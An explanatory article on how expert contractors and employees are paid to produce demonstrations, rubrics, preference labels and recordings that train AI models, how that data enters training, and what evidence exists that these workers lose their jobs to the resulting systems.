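# Workers paid to produce the training data that automates their own jobs

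## What is sold, who buys it, and how it enters a model

AI developers train their models partly on examples, labels and grades that people are paid to produce. Early buyers of this training data mostly wanted simple things, such as outlines around the cars in street photographs. Developers now also buy from doctors, lawyers, bankers, programmers and screenwriters, who show how they do their jobs or judge a model's attempts at them. A model trained on that material can do part of the same work. Most of these professionals are expert contractors, meaning freelancers whom a data vendor recruits and pays. The vendor sells their output to the developer. In other cases, an employer records its staff or asks them to write down what they know, and trains a model for use inside the company.

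### One task, from the analyst to the training run

Mercor, a data vendor in San Francisco, has published some of the tasks its experts write. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) includes one from investment banking. In it, the private equity firm TPG is considering buying a European wholesaler of heating and air-conditioning supplies, and its team has built a spreadsheet model of the purchase. The task is to calculate what investors would earn from a sale in fiscal year 2028 at 15 times earnings, and from a sale a year later at 16 times, if payroll grows by 7% a year instead of 5%. The task comes with a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring answers. There are ten criteria, each a number with a tolerance. An answer meets the first if it puts the investors' net annual return from the 2028 sale between 29.49% and 30.09%.

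Mercor made this task for a benchmark (a public test of models) and gives it away. Training tasks have mostly the same parts, usually with an ideal answer added.

Mercor interviews expert applicants for 30 to 45 minutes, then pays the promising ones to take a one- to two-hour test in writing prompts and rubrics. Once at work, the expert submits a prompt, and a reviewer approves it, rejects it or asks for changes. After the prompt is approved, the expert writes the rubric, which a reviewer also checks.

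*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes an process at Surge AI, a rival vendor, in which the ideal answer comes earlier. One expert writes the prompt and a reference answer, and then a rubric to fit that answer. A second expert reviews the work independently, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements. The first expert also tests every criterion on the language model that will later do the grading. If their verdicts differ, the criterion may be badly worded. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the model marked "his heart" as a violation, so the expert rewrote the criterion to specify repeated stressed consonants at the start of words.

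The finished task then goes to a developer whose name the analyst usually never learns. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) is a Chinese version of Josh Dzieza's reporting for The Verge, which draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. It reports that managers speak only of "the client", projects have code names, and contracts forbid workers who learn the client's name from telling even their colleagues. For tasks that involve using a computer, the vendor may supply a simulated workplace along with the prompts and rubrics. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) documents Surge's version, an invented company with orders, warranties and promotions, whose data includes conflicting timestamps and half-filled records. It comes as a single software package that plugs into the developer's training system.

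Developers rarely publish what happens next, but Surge has published a training run of its own. In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used 1,465 expert tasks from ten fields, including finance, to train Kimi-K2.7, a model that anyone can download and modify. Each task had a professional document, a question that the expert drew from recent work, and a rubric averaging about 11 criteria. They tested the model on 100 other tasks, where an answer passed only if it met every criterion. Before this training, the model passed 11.0%. After a first round on 600 tasks, with written feedback from another AI model, it passed 13.0%. After a second round on the remaining 865 tasks, in which its answers were scored against the experts' rubrics, it passed 24.5%. The best public score at the time was 30.7%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

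Surge sells this kind of task, so it has an interest in the result. Still, the trained model scored between 23% and 27% in all four of Surge's repeat tests, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. The experts' work also improved the model in fields other than their own. On a separate set of office tasks, from four sectors that the training data didn't cover, the share of tasks on which the model earned at least 90% of the available points rose from 20.0% to 33.7%.

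### What people hand over

The analyst's package is one of several things a worker can supply:

- A demonstration is a full example of good work on a task, which the model learns to imitate. Vendors call a written one a "golden output". Some projects also ask for a reasoning trace, in which the expert explains each step towards the answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking aloud.
- A label is a fact that a person attaches to a piece of material. One of the workers in Dzieza's reporting, a tutor whose employer had replaced him with a chatbot, listens to recorded conversations at a tenth of normal speed and marks to the millisecond when each speaker starts and stops.
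- A preference label records which of two model outputs a person thinks is better.
- A rubric states in advance what a good output must contain, so that someone else, or a machine, can do the grading.
- Recorded activity is the trail a person leaves while working, such as emails, files, edits and mouse clicks.

Vendors can stage work in order to record it. For the benchmark described in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), Mercor put bankers, consultants and lawyers into teams, gave them roles such as partner or associate, and had them carry out an invented project over five to ten days while one expert played the customer. The 33 projects produced an average of 166 files each, and the experts then wrote tasks that a model could solve only by working through those files. An employer doesn't need to stage projects, because its staff produce such files every day.

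### What the training does with it

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next word and picking among the likely ones. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the numbers inside the model.

Supervised training uses demonstrations. The model gets the prompt and the beginning of the expert's answer and predicts the next word, and the training procedure adjusts it to make the expert's actual word more probable. This repeats through the whole answer and then through thousands of others. Labels work the same way, except that the model predicts the label. Recorded activity can also be used, with the model predicting clicks and commands instead of words. *Agent-R²* (2026) used 3,000 worked examples to teach a small model to inspect files and operate software before any reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and receives scores for them.

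Preference labels feed reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF:

1. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score for how good a person would find it. In the usual version, the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers the higher one. Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of two points means about 88%.
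3. The original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

A few seconds of human judgement, careful or careless, thus influence the scores of a vast number of answers that no person reads. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists other weaknesses of reward models: they tend to pick up on superficial features such as length and formatting, and they need large numbers of comparisons.

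Gunjal and colleagues, then at the vendor Scale AI, propose replacing the reward model with a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If the ten criteria in the buyout task count equally, an answer that gets seven numbers right receives a reward of 0.7.

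The model makes several attempts at each prompt, eight in Surge's run, and training compares them with one another. A common formula subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Attempts above the average become more probable and those below it less so. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, calculate how often this happens when the reward is only pass or fail. On a prompt that the model gets right one time in ten, all eight attempts fail about 43% of the time. Partial credit usually lets the model learn from those attempts, because a near miss scores higher than a worse failure. Partial credit is much of what the developer pays for when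 an expert breaks a job into small checkable parts.

### Why developers turned to professionals

Large numbers of generalists still rate chatbots. Thousands of them work on Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic. In a Guardian report quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), one described having ten minutes per task. By about 2025, however, the industry had begun to worry that this kind of rating was reaching its limits. As 科技迷M recounts, it produced chatbots that were good at sounding clever but too unreliable for much real work. Programming was the exception, because a computer can run code to check whether it works, which lets a model learn by trial and error. Financial analyses and advertisements have no such test, so developers set out to create one and have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write down what makes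 work in their field good. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes this step as extending reinforcement learning to tasks without an automatic check.

Contributors also need more skill as models improve. A model learns most from tasks it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so vendors ask for prompts that current models fail on. Workers call these prompts "stumpers". Few people without banking experience could write a stumper about a leveraged buyout, or spot the error in a plausible answer to one.

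It is less clear how much of this expertise has to come from people. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model in several ways to answer medical questions, then scored it on a test with criteria written by physicians. The model scored 20.4% when trained to imitate expert answers and 34.8% when trained with rubrics written by human experts. With rubrics written by another AI model, it scored 35.9% if that model could see a reference answer and 32.0% if it could not. In this experiment, the human contribution that helped most was a good answer to work from, and it hardly mattered whether a person or a model turned that answer into a rubric. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta and colleagues argue that machine-written rubrics tend to miss what a user means but does not spell out, though Surge's business depends on that being true. Buyers hedge by using both sources. The chipmaker Nvidia,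 for example, buys expert data for its Nemotron models but still relies heavily on machine-generated data, according to a Chinese-language report, 金融界's *数据标注商Mercor估值飙升至200亿美元 英伟达(NVDA.US)或参投以加码开源AI* (2026).

### The size of the trade

Mercor is three years old. Riley's *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (2026) reports that it raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of October 2025, and that its annualized revenue had passed $2 billion in June. Surge AI had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, and Scale AI had $870 million. Meta has owned 49% of Scale since 2025. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) also names Micro1, as well as Outlier and DataAnnotation, the platforms through which Scale and Surge, respectively, recruit.

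Nobody has a good count of the workers. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), by Mercor's chief executive, puts the company's network at more than five million experts. The company earlier reported that about 30,000 professionals worked on its platform in a given week, less than 1% of that number. Scale AI advertises more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge had contracted with over a million labellers by 2025. One person can sign up with several vendors, so the sum of these figures would overstate the workforce, perhaps by a lot. The figures still show that many people are available to replace a contractor.

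The main buyers have been the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. 金融界 reports that most of Mercor's past revenue came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers of closed models, and that Nvidia paid it tens of millions of dollars in a single recent quarter. Mercor already sells to some ordinary companies as well. Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures, a Mercor investor, expects such companies to become large buyers too, now that freely available models are getting good enough to build on.

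### Contractors and employees

Ordinary companies need some knowledge that a vendor's experts cannot fully provide. Foody distinguishes knowing how to do a task from knowing how a specific company does it, with its own systems, policies and standards. Thousands of bankers can model a buyout, but perhaps four people at a given bank know which of its client records are unreliable and whom to call about them. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without having written it down and may be unable to state it fully. To get it into a model, the employer has to record those four people at work or persuade them to explain what they know.

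Training a model may not take much of the experts' time. Bansal and colleagues, who work at the investment company Vanguard, had subject-matter experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain why each was good or bad. The researchers turned the explanations into a rubric, checked it against the experts' grades, and had a language model apply it throughout training, so the experts were needed only once. In tests on public question sets, the improvement was modest, at most 6% on one measure of search quality.

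A contractor sells professional knowledge to a buyer they don't know, and if one analyst turns a project down, the vendor recruits another. An employee gives knowledge that few others have to the company that decides whether to keep them. Contractors may produce bad data by rushing a rubric to save time, while employees may leave steps out of their explanations to protect their jobs.

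## What drivers, programmers, doctors and office workers hand over

Some jobs leave a much fuller record of the work than others. A test car logs every turn of the steering wheel, while a doctor's note gives the outcome of an examination but little about how the doctor reached it. AI developers therefore collect different material in each occupation, and each collection has its own gaps.

### Driving

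Companies that build self-driving cars record what a car's cameras, radar and laser scanners detect, along with what the human driver does with the wheel and pedals. In the simplest use of these records, a model learns to imitate the driver by predicting the driver's next movements from the scene. The records cover ordinary driving well but contain few dangerous situations, because good drivers seldom get into them. A model that drifts slightly towards the kerb soon reaches a position that no driver in its data was in, and its next prediction is likely to be worse. *ChauffeurNet* (2018), a paper by Waymo researchers, describes this problem. The researchers had 30 million examples, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving, but plain imitation still could not handle complex situations. The model did better when they added artificial examples in which the car began off course and had to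 recover, and penalized collisions during training.

Safety drivers sit behind the wheel of a test car and take over when the software makes a mistake. Each takeover gives the developer a real example of what the software was about to do and what a person did instead. The log doesn't record the driver's reason, so if the driver braked because a child on the pavement looked about to run into the road, an engineer has to work that out from the video.

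Uber wants to collect similar comparisons without giving the software control of the car. In January 2026 it announced AV Labs, a division that gathers driving data for robotaxi companies. According to *Uber launches an 'AV Labs' division to gather driving data*, Uber expects to run a partner's software in "shadow mode" while a person drives, and to flag every moment when the person does something different from what the software would have done. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Uber to deploy 500 Hyundai Ioniq 5 electric SUV with sensors* reports that Uber also planned to put 500 Hyundais with extra sensors on the road in 2026. CBS News' *Uber looks to cash in on self-driving cars* describes a parallel effort with companies that manage fleets on Uber's platform. In *Uber wants to turn its millions of drivers into a sensor grid*, Uber's technology chief says the company eventually wants sensors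 in its drivers' own cars.

A car also needs to recognize what is in front of it. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report published by Dawn, describes the people who label images so that cars can distinguish a pedestrian from a tree. The work requires eyesight and patience but no driving experience.

In October 2025, Uber announced a pilot in which US drivers could earn extra money between trips by recording speech in particular languages or accents, submitting photos or uploading documents such as menus. Fortune (2025) asked whether the drivers were training their replacements. Axios' *Uber wants drivers to train AI in their free time* (2025) reports Uber's answer that the tasks have nothing to do with its robotaxi partnerships. That is plausible, since a Spanish menu would not help a car learn to drive. Models learn what drivers know about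 driving from their trips. The sociologist Casilli (2025), in *AI, Uber, and the Great Digital Labor Convergence*, argues that Uber had been taking data from drivers for years and that only the payment was new. Gil (2026) reports in *Uber’s Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area* that Uber and its partners Nuro and Lucid began testing robotaxis on public roads with no safety driver in November 2026.

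### Programming

Programmers leave better records of their work than almost anyone. The systems that store their code record every change, who made it and usually why. Contractors add worked solutions for models to imitate and tasks that a computer can grade. A typical task includes a program with a bug, a description of the bug, and tests that fail until the bug is fixed. The test results become the model's reward, so once a programmer has written the tests, the model can make thousands of attempts without a person checking them.

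Tests cover only the cases their author thought of, and they can reject a good repair or accept a bad one. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 programmers review 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source projects. The reviewers flagged 38% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61% for tests that might reject a valid solution, and OpenAI kept 500 tasks. The reviewers supplied a sense of what a competent colleague would have done with the same bug report, which the tests lacked.

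Programmers who use AI tools also produce training data as they work, because the tool logs each suggestion and what the programmer did with it. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, explained in 2025 how it trains its autocomplete model on such logs. In its example, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor reported that its new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

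Accepting a code suggestion takes a second or two. The log of that choice doesn't record whether the code caused a failure a year later, or whether the team had already rejected the same design in a meeting.

### Medicine

A label on a medical image records a doctor's judgment. For a study published in 2016, Google had 54 eye doctors grade 128,175 photographs of retinas for damage caused by diabetes, with three to seven doctors grading each photograph. The model learned to predict the grade, but not what to tell the patient or how to treat someone who has other problems besides diabetes. Medical images don't always go to doctors. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller, told AFP about spending whole days zooming in on the wounds of dead people and outlining them for AI meant to write autopsy reports. An outline shows the model where the wound is, but a pathologist also has to say what caused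 it.

Doctors who grade written answers pass on more of their judgement. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for judging replies in 5,000 medical conversations. A criterion can reward a model for asking about a symptom the person hasn't mentioned or for sending them to an emergency department. But the doctors see only text, whereas in a consulting room they might also notice that a patient is pale or avoiding a question.

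Doctors do no extra work to provide clinical notes as training data, because they write them anyway. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, collected 7.25 million notes on 387,144 patients from four hospitals of NYU Langone Health in New York. Doctors, nurse practitioners and other staff had written them over about ten years. The researchers hid 15% of the text at random and trained a small model, NYUTron, to fill in the gaps. They then trained it to predict outcomes such as readmission, for which they used 506,740 discharge notes, each labeled with whether the patient was back in hospital within 30 days. These labels came from the hospital's records, so no doctor had to label the notes.

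Given one patient who returned and one who did not, NYUTron ranked the returning patient as the higher risk about 80% of the time. The usual method, which relies on a few numbers such as length of stay, did so about 75% of the time. The researchers also gave six doctors 20 discharge summaries. The typical doctor identified half of the patients who came back, while NYUTron identified 82% with the same rate of false alarms, but 20 cases is a very small sample.

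From January to April 2022, the model processed notes as doctors signed them, without affecting anyone's care. It flagged 2,692 of the 3,271 patients who were readmitted, but about four in five of its warnings were wrong. Six doctors later reviewed 100 of the readmissions it had correctly predicted and judged 27 preventable. NYU Langone Health has since said that its hospitals use the tool.

NYUTron uses what doctors observed to predict what will happen to a patient, which is much less than knowing how to treat one. Jiang and colleagues assume that the records contain all clinically useful data and the staff's decision-making, which seems too strong. A note contains only the reasoning that a doctor had time to write down and was willing to sign, and much of the text isn't reasoning at all. The method in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) removes repeated and templated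 text, and models predict about as well from what is left.

Models trained on a larger collection of notes still needed labelled outcomes. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, trained a later family of models on a collection of NYU Langone records about 20 times as large, mixed with internet text. Without training on specific outcomes, both these models and general-purpose ones did poorly on four of five prediction tasks. With that training, a modest-sized model beat general-purpose models up to 70 times larger that had been trained on the same outcomes.

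### Finance, law and journalism

Professionals in these fields mostly hand over corrections and criteria. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) describes a Mercor listing that seeks experienced financial advisers to audit how a model builds a portfolio, assesses a client's risk tolerance and plans retirement withdrawals, and to explain its mistakes. Other projects need someone to check whether a simulated client conversation would pass a compliance review.

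Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language consultant who worked for Mercor, recalled in a podcast cited by InvestmentNews that within weeks she had nothing left to correct in the model's output. Her account shows how quickly a model can learn what an expert can correct in a set of similar tasks. It is weaker evidence about the rest of her profession's work, because her assignment ended once the model stopped making errors in those tasks.

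The staged projects described earlier, in which bankers and lawyers spend days working for an invented client, record more of the job. The files show which documents the team consulted, how it handled conflicting figures and what it redid after the client changed the request. Mercor has also bought a start-up that builds imitations of office software such as Slack and Salesforce, for training models to move between programs as an employee would. But an expert playing a client has no savings at stake. The projects rarely call for an adviser to talk a frightened retiree out of selling everything during a crash, or for a lawyer to sense that the other side is bluffing.

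Journalists also do this work. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a reporter who has worked for Meta compares AI to a car and people to its fuel. A journalist who rewrites or grades a model's article passes on what an editor knows about accuracy, structure and tone. The text shows much less of how a reporter persuaded a reluctant source to talk.

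### Physical work

Text contains little about how to fold a towel, so robot developers buy videos of people doing it. Hürriyet Daily News' *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* describes Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, who straps a smartphone to her head and records herself slicing mangoes in her kitchen in Chennai. At Objectways, a data company in the same state, workers with head-mounted cameras fold towels in a model bathroom. BriefTea's *Indian workers film daily tasks to train AI robots*, which summarizes a BBC report from October 2026, says that hundreds of thousands of people in India are paid for such recordings, including some who film themselves cutting hair.

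A camera on the forehead shows what the hands do and in what order, but not how hard the knife presses or how ripe fruit feels. The developer must also translate the movements of a human hand into those of a gripper with perhaps two fingers. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) describes one method that reduces a video to a rough sketch of the movement's path, which a robot can then adapt to similar tasks. The paper also cites a surgical robot that learned to stitch from recordings of keyhole operations.

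When a person steers the robot through a task by remote control, the log contains the exact commands the robot needs, so no one has to translate human movements into robot ones. In 2023 researchers at Stanford and other universities presented ALOHA, a system in which the operator moves one pair of small robot arms and a second pair copies them. After about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, the robot could slot a battery into place or open a small condiment cup in 80% to 90% of attempts. But every hour of data occupies a robot, and people are slower and clumsier working through a machine than with their bare hands, so the log may show much less skill than they have at the job.

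### Office work inside a company

Cullen and colleagues describe software that tracks an employee's routine, such as clicking through applications, copying data between forms and producing reports, and then builds a program to repeat it. Meta records employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI agents, and tools such as COLLEAGUE.SKILL turn a colleague's messages and documents into instructions for a model. Employers already collect plenty of data on their workers. In an OECD survey that Cullen and colleagues cite, about 90% of US firms said they monitor their workers in some way. Three quarters collected data through monitoring, and most of those firms gave workers no way to opt out.

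These recordings show how a clerk files an expense report, but not why the clerk questions one report and approves another. In early 2025, Cullen and colleagues asked 1,039 full-time US workers how much they knew that was not in their employer's documents and training materials. In areas such as dealing with clients and managing projects, more than 80% said they had at least some such knowledge, and at least 40% said "a lot". About 60% had useful information in private messages, and a similar share had some in their prompts to AI tools on personal accounts. People may overrate what only they know, but the documents are probably still far from complete.

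### Customer support

In customer support, researchers have traced workers' skills into a model and from there to their colleagues. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large US software company. The customers were small businesses, and a typical chat took about 40 minutes.

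The company bought an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Its developer had trained it further on customer chats labelled with results, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, and had given more weight to chats by top performers. The best agents tend to ask more questions before they propose a solution, which saves them from solving the wrong problem. It is hard to write a rule for when to ask another question, but a model can learn the pattern from examples. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and relevant documents to the agent, who could use, edit or ignore them.

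Most agents who got the assistant received it between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Each agent needed a training session first, and only two people gave these sessions, so members of the same team started at different times. The researchers could therefore compare agents who had the assistant with agents who did not have it yet, adjusting for each agent's usual performance and experience. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%, from a starting average of 1.97. Agents finished chats faster and handled more of them at once, with no significant change in the share of problems solved or in customer satisfaction. The effects were similar in a pilot with about 50 agents, where the company chose at random who got the assistant.

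The weakest fifth of agents gained 36%. After two months with the assistant, new agents did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. When the system broke down, agents who had followed its suggestions closely still finished chats faster than before they had the assistant. The weaker agents' messages also became more like those of the strongest, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat this as only suggestive because customers' questions may have changed too.

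The assistant saved the most time on moderately rare problems, where it had enough examples but many agents had little experience. It offered no suggestions on topics for which it had too few examples.

The top fifth of agents, whose chats had counted for more in training, did not solve significantly more problems per hour. The share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction both fell slightly, possibly because accepting an adequate suggestion was easier than thinking of a better answer. Top agents benefited a little from politer customers, and agents at every skill level became less likely to quit. The top agents adopted the suggestions as quickly as everyone else. This could make later versions of the model worse, since it continues to learn from their chats, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no such decline during the study.

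The researchers had no data on individual pay, so the study does not show whether the top agents were paid anything for what the model learned from them. They suggest that companies may need to reward people for contributing to training, since good agents now produce valuable data as well as satisfying customers. One manager told them that some contact centres already have skilled workers review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. They roughly estimate that the company they studied could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work, but they could not see whether it hired fewer people.

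### Earlier machines that copied skill

Employers tried to store workers' skill in machines long before neural networks. In the late 1940s General Electric built machine tools that recorded a machinist's movements on magnetic tape while he made a part, then replayed them to make more. The tape held his movements but not his judgement. A machinist would slow down if he heard the cutter straining, but the tape ran at the same speed through harder metal. Most manufacturers later adopted numerical control, in which a programmer works out the cuts from a drawing. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble argued that managers preferred it partly because it took control away from machinists. Numerical control also suited the complicated aircraft parts that the US Air Force wanted.

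In the 1980s, companies built expert systems, programs made of if-then rules that engineers drew from long interviews with specialists. Campbell Soup commissioned one with about 150 rules, based on interviews with Aldo Cimino, who had looked after its giant sterilizing cookers for more than 40 years and was close to retirement. Such interviews were slow, experts could not state everything they did, and the rules often failed in situations nobody had foreseen.

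With both technologies, a company could still identify what each person had contributed. It could erase a machinist's tape or delete the rules that came from a particular expert.

### How a correction ends up in a model's weights

Today a worker's contribution can pass through several forms, and it becomes harder to find in each. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, illustrate this with a hypothetical support worker. An AI assistant drafts an unsuitable reply to a customer, and the worker replaces it with an approved exception for hardship. The correction then goes through these stages:

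1. **Log entry.** The system stores the draft, the worker's version and the worker's identity.
2. **Approved example.** A quality team reviews the new reply and adds it to a collection that the assistant searches when a similar case comes up.
3. **Training pair.** The draft and the correction become a preference label, with the worker's version marked as the better one.
4. **Weights.** The company uses many such pairs to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights (the numbers that training adjusts) attached to an existing model.
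5. **Successor.** The company builds the adapter into its next assistant. A later model may also learn from that assistant's answers without ever receiving the original correction.

A company can find and delete a worker's correction while it is stored in a log or a collection of examples, if the company recorded who wrote it and where the copies went. Once a model has been trained on the correction, nobody can simply subtract its effect from the weights. Each training example shifts many weights slightly, and the size and direction of the shift depend on where earlier examples left them, so the correction also changed every later shift a little.

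The available remedies are crude. Statistical methods can only roughly estimate how much one example influenced a model. The company can delete the whole adapter, but this also removes every other worker's contribution. It can retrain without the correction, but this is expensive and possible only if it kept the original data. Techniques for making a trained model "unlearn" something are hard to verify and can damage its other abilities. As Ekelhart and colleagues point out, a rule that erases logs after 90 days has no effect on a model trained on them in the second week.

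A worker who leaves takes the skill along but usually loses access to the prompts, examples and stored notes that made the assistant useful. The company keeps these, and it also has a claim to them because it paid for the work and they may contain clients' secrets. Dividing the material fairly would require knowing who contributed what, and Ekelhart and colleagues argue that companies must build this record-keeping into their systems from the start. They propose that systems record each item's contributor, source and purpose when they store it, and again whenever they turn it into something else. They would also separate each stored lesson from the client's details so that a worker could take the lesson away, though they leave open whether software can do this reliably. An exit procedure would then list everything a departing worker contributed and either export it, delete it or, if it had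 already gone into the model's weights, mark it as impossible to remove. Current workplace systems have only some of these features.

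## Do the people who trained the systems lose their jobs?

People who train a model may lose their own jobs to it, see their occupation shrink, or run out of training work once the model is good enough. A shrinking occupation also hurts colleagues who never sold any data. Reporters have found only a handful of people who lost a job to a system they had trained, and in most of those cases something else could explain the loss. There is stronger evidence that AI has reduced work for freelance writers, translators and young office workers. Data vendors are growing fast, but many of their projects end abruptly.

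### Trainers who lost their own jobs

Kathryn Sullivan worked at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia for 25 years. In her last few years there, she wrote scripts for the bank's chatbot, Bumblebee, and tested its answers. In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA’s AI debacle a case study in what not to do*, she recalls being excited about a tool that would spare her menial tasks. SBS's *Kathryn lost her banking job to a chatbot* reports that she expected the bank to give her another job afterwards. In late July 2025, the bank made her and 44 other customer service workers redundant.

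According to ITPro, the bank argued that its AI had cut calls by 2,000 a week. According to TechRadar's *Now that's an embarassing U-turn*, the union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to declare the roles redundant. It offered the workers a way to stay, but Sullivan told the bank's annual meeting that some of the jobs offered differed from the ones people had lost.

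The headlines overstate the link between Sullivan's training work and the system that was to replace her. She worked on a messaging service, but the bank had announced that a "voice bot" would take over the 45 roles. These reports don't describe any of the other 44 workers as trainers.

TikTok's whole Trust and Safety department in Berlin, which moderated videos, lost its work. On 28 July 2025 the company announced that it would cut about 165 of its 400 jobs in the city, 150 of them in that department, according to Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2025). heise online's *Berlin* reports that the moderators had trained the AI that was taking over. But TikTok planned to give part of the work to outside contractors, so some of the jobs moved to other people. The company did not say how many. The dismissals went ahead after months of strikes, with severance pay of at least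 €17,000, according to Particle.news' *TikTok Berlin Moderation Layoffs Finalized as Social Plan Is Set*.

The cause is harder to establish at GlobalLogic, where automation, retaliation or a project winding down could each explain the layoffs. In August 2025 the company laid off more than 200 of the contractors who rated and rewrote answers for Google's AI products (Goreja, 2025, citing WIRED). Some of them feared that they had trained their replacement, and internal documents seen by WIRED suggested that GlobalLogic was using the raters' judgements to build an automatic rater. But the raters had also been campaigning over pay and job security. In February, Fortune (2025) had reported a team leader's complaint that the company brought in a new policy on workers' "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay. According to Tom's Hardware, two workers complained of retaliation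 to the National Labor Relations Board, while the official explanation was that the project was winding down.

Many expert contractors lose work to AI before they start training models. 科技迷M describes Katya, a content marketer whose work disappeared after ChatGPT came out, and Chris, who wrote episodes of an unscripted television show. In late 2024 the producers told Chris they would manage with minimal staff, and he later learned they were drafting episodes with ChatGPT. The following October he accepted an offer to write a science-fiction screenplay for an AI company. Katya's and Chris's training work came after these losses and so can't have caused them, though it may put other writers out of work.

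Many trainers expect to lose their jobs to the systems they train. The Communications Workers of America, a union, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 US data workers for the union's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. About 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. The survey did not track whether any of them later lost their jobs.

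### Employment in the occupations that supplied the data

The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen followed millions of US workers through records from the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared changes in employment within the same firm and month so that they would not mistake a firm's general troubles for an effect of AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) puts this relative decline at 13%, and *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) puts it at 16%. The figures differ because the three researchers updated their estimate.

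The actual fall in young workers' employment was smaller than the 13% relative decline. Between late 2022 and July 2025, their employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 6%, while employment of older workers in the same occupations grew. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell further, by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022.

Young developers also faced rising interest rates in those years, and cutbacks at technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic. Comparing workers within firms removes some of these effects, but a firm short of money may stop hiring junior programmers before it stops hiring cleaners, with or without AI. 科技迷M notes that, apart from the 2008 crisis and the pandemic, hiring in the US was at its lowest in decades. Chandar (2025) found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in a monthly government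 survey of households. That survey covers far fewer young workers in any one occupation than ADP does, so it could easily miss a decline limited to them.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* also covers Johnston and Makridis (2025), who found that employment and total wages rose on average in the more exposed sectors but fell where AI could directly replace people. In October 2026, Goldman Sachs concluded that AI was weakening hiring, particularly of younger workers, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). AI probably explains some of the decline among young workers, but how much is uncertain.

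Lost work is easier to attribute to AI among freelance writers, because ChatGPT arrived suddenly and freelancers have no notice period. Hui, Reshef and Zhou compared freelancers on the platform Upwork who offered services such as writing and proofreading with freelancers in less affected fields, before and after the launch. The more affected group got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Highly rated freelancers did no better than the rest. The effects are small, but they were measured in the first months after the launch, when the model was much weaker than those available today.

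Google trained early versions of Google Translate on documents that professionals had translated for the United Nations and the European Union. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared US regions and found that translator employment grew more slowly where people took up Google Translate more quickly. They estimate that the US would otherwise have had about 28,000 more translator jobs by 2023. Most of these jobs were never created, so no particular translator lost them. Regions that adopt new software quickly may also differ in other ways, which makes this weaker evidence than a study of a sudden launch.

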